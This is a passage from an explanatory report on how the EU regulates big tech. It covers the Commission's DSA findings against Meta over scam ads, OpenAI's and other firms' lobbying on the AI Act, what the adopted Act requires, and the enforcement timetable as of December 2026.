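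According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), a Commission spokesperson said these were the first commitments the Commission had accepted from Meta under the DSA. Asked why the other investigations were taking so long, the spokesperson said platforms had not offered strong enough commitments in those areas. That explains the lack of settlements better than it explains the delay, because the Commission can also end a case by ruling against a company. Stanciuc's *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (2026) reported that the October 2025 findings on researchers' access to data were also still unresolved.

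On 3 December, three days after the settlement, the Commission issued new preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. It said millions of deceptive advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures who had supposedly made money from an investment. The Commission also said Meta had failed to adapt its measures for detecting fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk, and had not given users adequate tools to report them.

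In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission wrote that the risk from scam advertisements had "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta submitted a risk assessment in September 2023, less than three months after Breton had written approvingly that its preparedness was "on its way". If the Commission is right, Meta had people doing the paperwork that the DSA requires, but this did not lead it to fix the problem.

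Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which relays an Associated Press report. The company can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. As of early December 2026, the Commission had apparently never fined Meta under the DSA.

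## What did the companies seek from the AI Act, and what did they do after the trip?

On 20 June 2023, three days before Altman met Breton, TIME magazine published documents about OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, which Perrigo (2023) had obtained from the Commission through freedom-of-information requests. In them, OpenAI accepted that there would be a law and objected to particular clauses, most of which affected its own products. This is less damning than the headline, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, but the story made OpenAI look hypocritical because Altman had spent the previous month touring capitals and calling for global AI regulation.

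### What OpenAI asked for

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, the employees worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

The Commission had been in contact with OpenAI before Breton's trip. The files it released to da Silva, in *Exchanges with OpenAI*, include a record of a meeting on 13 April 2022 and a record of a meeting in San Francisco, with no date in its title. Da Silva requested the files seven weeks before the trip, so the San Francisco record probably concerns an earlier visit by officials.

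In September 2022 OpenAI set out its views in a seven-page white paper, which it sent to officials at the Commission and the Council, where the member states negotiate. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and the paper dealt mainly with the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E.

OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The Council's draft exempted providers of general-purpose systems if their instructions excluded such uses, but withdrew the exemption if a provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this discouraged companies from studying how their models might be misused, since those that did could lose the exemption. It suggested exempting providers that excluded high-risk uses, regularly assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against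 it. The criticism of the drafting was fair, but the proposed change would also have suited OpenAI very well, because it said it already did these things.

In the paper, OpenAI also wanted Parliament to delete an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it generated text that falsely appeared to be human-made and authentic. GPT-3 could generate such text. OpenAI preferred to rely on the Act's transparency rules, under which providers would label AI-generated content and tell users when they were dealing with an AI. It named watermarking as one suitable safeguard. When Altman offered in June 2023 to show Breton OpenAI's work on watermarks, he was returning to a measure the company had already proposed as an alternative to high-risk status.

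OpenAI also wanted to make safety updates quickly. Under the draft, any "substantial modification" to a high-risk system required a new conformity assessment, a check that the system met the law's requirements. OpenAI said this could delay improvements such as an update to catch new forms of hate speech. It proposed exempting safety changes unless the system's provider could reasonably expect them to harm people's health, safety or rights. If harm emerged later, the provider would have to undo the change and have the system reassessed before reintroducing it.

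OpenAI's last request concerned education and employment. The draft classed AI used for recruitment as high-risk, including for "advertising vacancies". One OpenAI customer used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions. Read literally, the draft could have put that tool in the same category as software that rejects applicants, even though a person reviewed each description and decided whether to publish it. OpenAI asked lawmakers to limit the category to systems that decide whether someone is suitable for a job. It made the same argument about AI that drafts exam questions for people to select and edit. It agreed that AI should be classed as high-risk if it makes hiring decisions or is a main input to them.

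On 31 March 2023, four months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI demonstrated the chatbot's safety features to the Commission. An employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", which meant releasing models and adjusting them based on how the public used them. OpenAI also told officials it could instruct its AI to refuse requests for information on making dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that researchers had got around such refusals with carefully worded prompts.

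Two campaigners who read the white paper for TIME were unimpressed. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summarised it as "trust us to self-regulate" and complained that OpenAI boasted about its safeguards but resisted lawmakers' attempts to make them a legal minimum. His criticism is a little harsh, because OpenAI's proposed wording would have made some safeguards a condition of the exemption. But the conditions were loose, and OpenAI would largely have decided what counted as "reasonable". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its input and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The request explains why OpenAI wrote the paper, but it doesn't answer Leufer's criticism of its contents.

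### Did the lobbying work?

Perrigo judged that OpenAI's effort "appears to have been a success", and Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told him, "They got what they asked for." Parliament's June 2023 text did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk, and it left out the amendment on content that appears human-made.

Parliament's text was a negotiating position, although Perrigo called it final. The first trilogue began on 14 June, immediately after Parliament's vote, according to the Council of the EU (2023).

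It is also hard to show that OpenAI caused the changes. OpenAI had sent the white paper to the Commission and the Council, but the amendment came from Parliament. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that six months later, in March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators still wanted to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. They had dropped the idea by 26 April, when Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported the deletion.

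OpenAI had four lobbying meetings with Parliament in March. Google and Microsoft also had four each that month, and the American Chamber of Commerce had seven. Others had been making the same case since 2022. Perrigo (2023) reported in *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* that Google told commissioners' offices in summer 2022 that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk". That October, the US government warned that imposing the Act's risk-management duties on all providers of such systems would be "very burdensome", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

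Lawmakers also had their own reason to change course, because the Act sorted AI by its use and a model like GPT-4 has no single use. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, made this point to Perrigo in April 2023. OpenAI may have helped persuade Parliament, but so many people were pushing for the same change that its contribution is impossible to isolate.

### What Meta, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia wanted

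The companies kept lobbying during the trilogues. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations and 12 were with civil society. Meetings peaked in June and July, around the time of Breton's trip.

Meta sent the member states a 134-page document modelled on the negotiators' table, which compared the three institutions' versions of the law. Meta added a fourth column, "Meta's suggestion", and rewrote dozens of articles and sub-articles. It opposed duties to disclose copyrighted training material, arguing that the AI Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright", and objected to reporting its models' environmental impact.

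Google and Microsoft also opposed disclosing copyrighted material. Google wanted the law to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. Foundation models were Parliament's term for powerful models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and exempt models that companies had not put on the market. It also wanted to limit the transparency duties to images, audio and video, while Google wanted to limit them to deepfakes. Either change would have exempted most of what chatbots produce.

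Nvidia seems to have taken no public position on the AI Act in 2022 or 2023. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said little publicly about politics before 2023. The Act's main duties fall on companies that develop or use AI systems, not on those that supply the chips.

Some of the most effective opposition came from within Europe. More than 150 European companies signed an open letter warning that the rules for foundation models would bring disproportionate costs. Fortune (2023) reported that in November 2023 Germany, France and Italy rejected binding rules for these models and proposed that providers regulate themselves. France had hopes for its start-up Mistral, and Germany for Aleph Alpha. The three governments' opposition nearly prevented a deal, which suggests that American companies were not alone in weakening the law.

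### What the adopted Act requires

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in December 2023, and the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The Act kept the risk tiers for AI systems and added a chapter that regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Commission guidelines set the threshold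 for counting as a general-purpose model about a hundred times lower (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Set against this law, OpenAI's requests had mixed results:

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | Does the adopted Act match it? |
|---|---|
| No high-risk status by default for general-purpose AI | Yes, but providers have a separate set of duties |
| No high-risk status for content that passes as human-made | Yes; providers must mark AI-generated content instead |
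| No reassessment after safety updates | No general exemption, though changes planned in the original assessment do not trigger a new one |
| Narrower education and employment categories | Partly; the categories remain broad, but systems that do not materially influence decisions can escape them |

The tool for drafting job descriptions would very likely avoid high-risk status under the last of these rules. The rule is weak because the provider decides whether its own tool qualifies. Parliament's legal service warned during the negotiations that an earlier version left companies "wide room" to decide whether their systems were high-risk.

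Meta's Llama models also benefit from an exemption for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Their providers are free of some of the documentation duties, unless the models have systemic risk. By Meta's figures, training the largest Llama 3.1 model took nearly four times the computing needed for a model to be presumed to have systemic risk.

### Who joined the AI Pact

The Commission announced the first signatories of the AI Pact on 25 September 2024, nine days after Breton resigned. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) lists three core pledges:

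- adopt a strategy for governing AI and working towards compliance with the Act;
- identify systems that the Act is likely to class as high-risk;
- promote knowledge of AI among staff.

More than half of the signatories made further pledges, such as ensuring human oversight or labelling deepfakes. The three core pledges required much less than the early compliance EU officials had described to Reuters in May 2023. A company could keep all of them by making plans, drawing up a list and training staff, without changing any product.

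OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the pact. Meta did not, saying that it was concentrating on complying with the AI Act itself and might join later. That was reasonable, given how little the pact added, but less supportive than Meta's position in June 2023, when Nick Clegg said that the company supported the pact's objectives. It is unclear whether Nvidia joined, since the Commission's announcement did not name the signatories. The Commission said that companies could sign up at any time until the Act fully applied.

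### Meta's campaign and the code of practice

By August 2024 Meta was openly criticising EU rules on AI. That month Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, the head of Spotify, complained in a joint statement that Europe's "fragmented regulatory structure" was holding back open-source developers (Greenberg, in *Meta, Spotify Chiefs Push Back at EU Open-Source AI Regulation*). Part of the grievance was that EU regulators had recently delayed Meta's plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts, which had little to do with the AI Act.

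The following month, Meta and other companies published an open letter asking for more consistent rules. Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, found the letter vague and noted that Meta was the only big name in AI to sign, according to GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*.

A clearer split with OpenAI came in July 2025 over the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The voluntary code gives providers of general-purpose models guidance on how to meet the Act's binding requirements on transparency, safety and copyright, and the Commission uses it as a benchmark for compliance. OpenAI and Mistral signed, according to City AM's *Meta*. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Anthropic also signed, while Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

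Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign the code of practice. Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) noted that Meta still had to obey the law from 2 August, but would have to find its own way to comply. Kaplan's complaint is hard to reconcile with the fact that Meta's main competitors signed, although Meta's open models do present a different problem, because Meta cannot control what people do with a model after they download it.

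More than 110 firms, including Airbus, ASML and Siemens, asked von der Leyen for a two-year "clock stop" on enforcing the AI Act. In 2026, they got part of what they had asked for.

### The timetable in December 2026

Parliament adopted the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which amended the Act, in June 2026. The resulting law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules but left the transparency rules alone, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The main dates are now:

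| Rules | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| Transparency towards users | August 2026 | In force |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

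Critics disagreed about whether the change went too far or not far enough. Campaign groups accused the Commission of adopting Big Tech's lobbying messages in its plans to reopen the AI Act and other digital laws. The Business and Human Rights Centre put these allegations to the companies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly gave the EU more time.

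The delay helps OpenAI and Meta less than it helps companies that sell recruitment software or medical devices. The main duties of OpenAI and Meta under the Act come from their general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026 (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).
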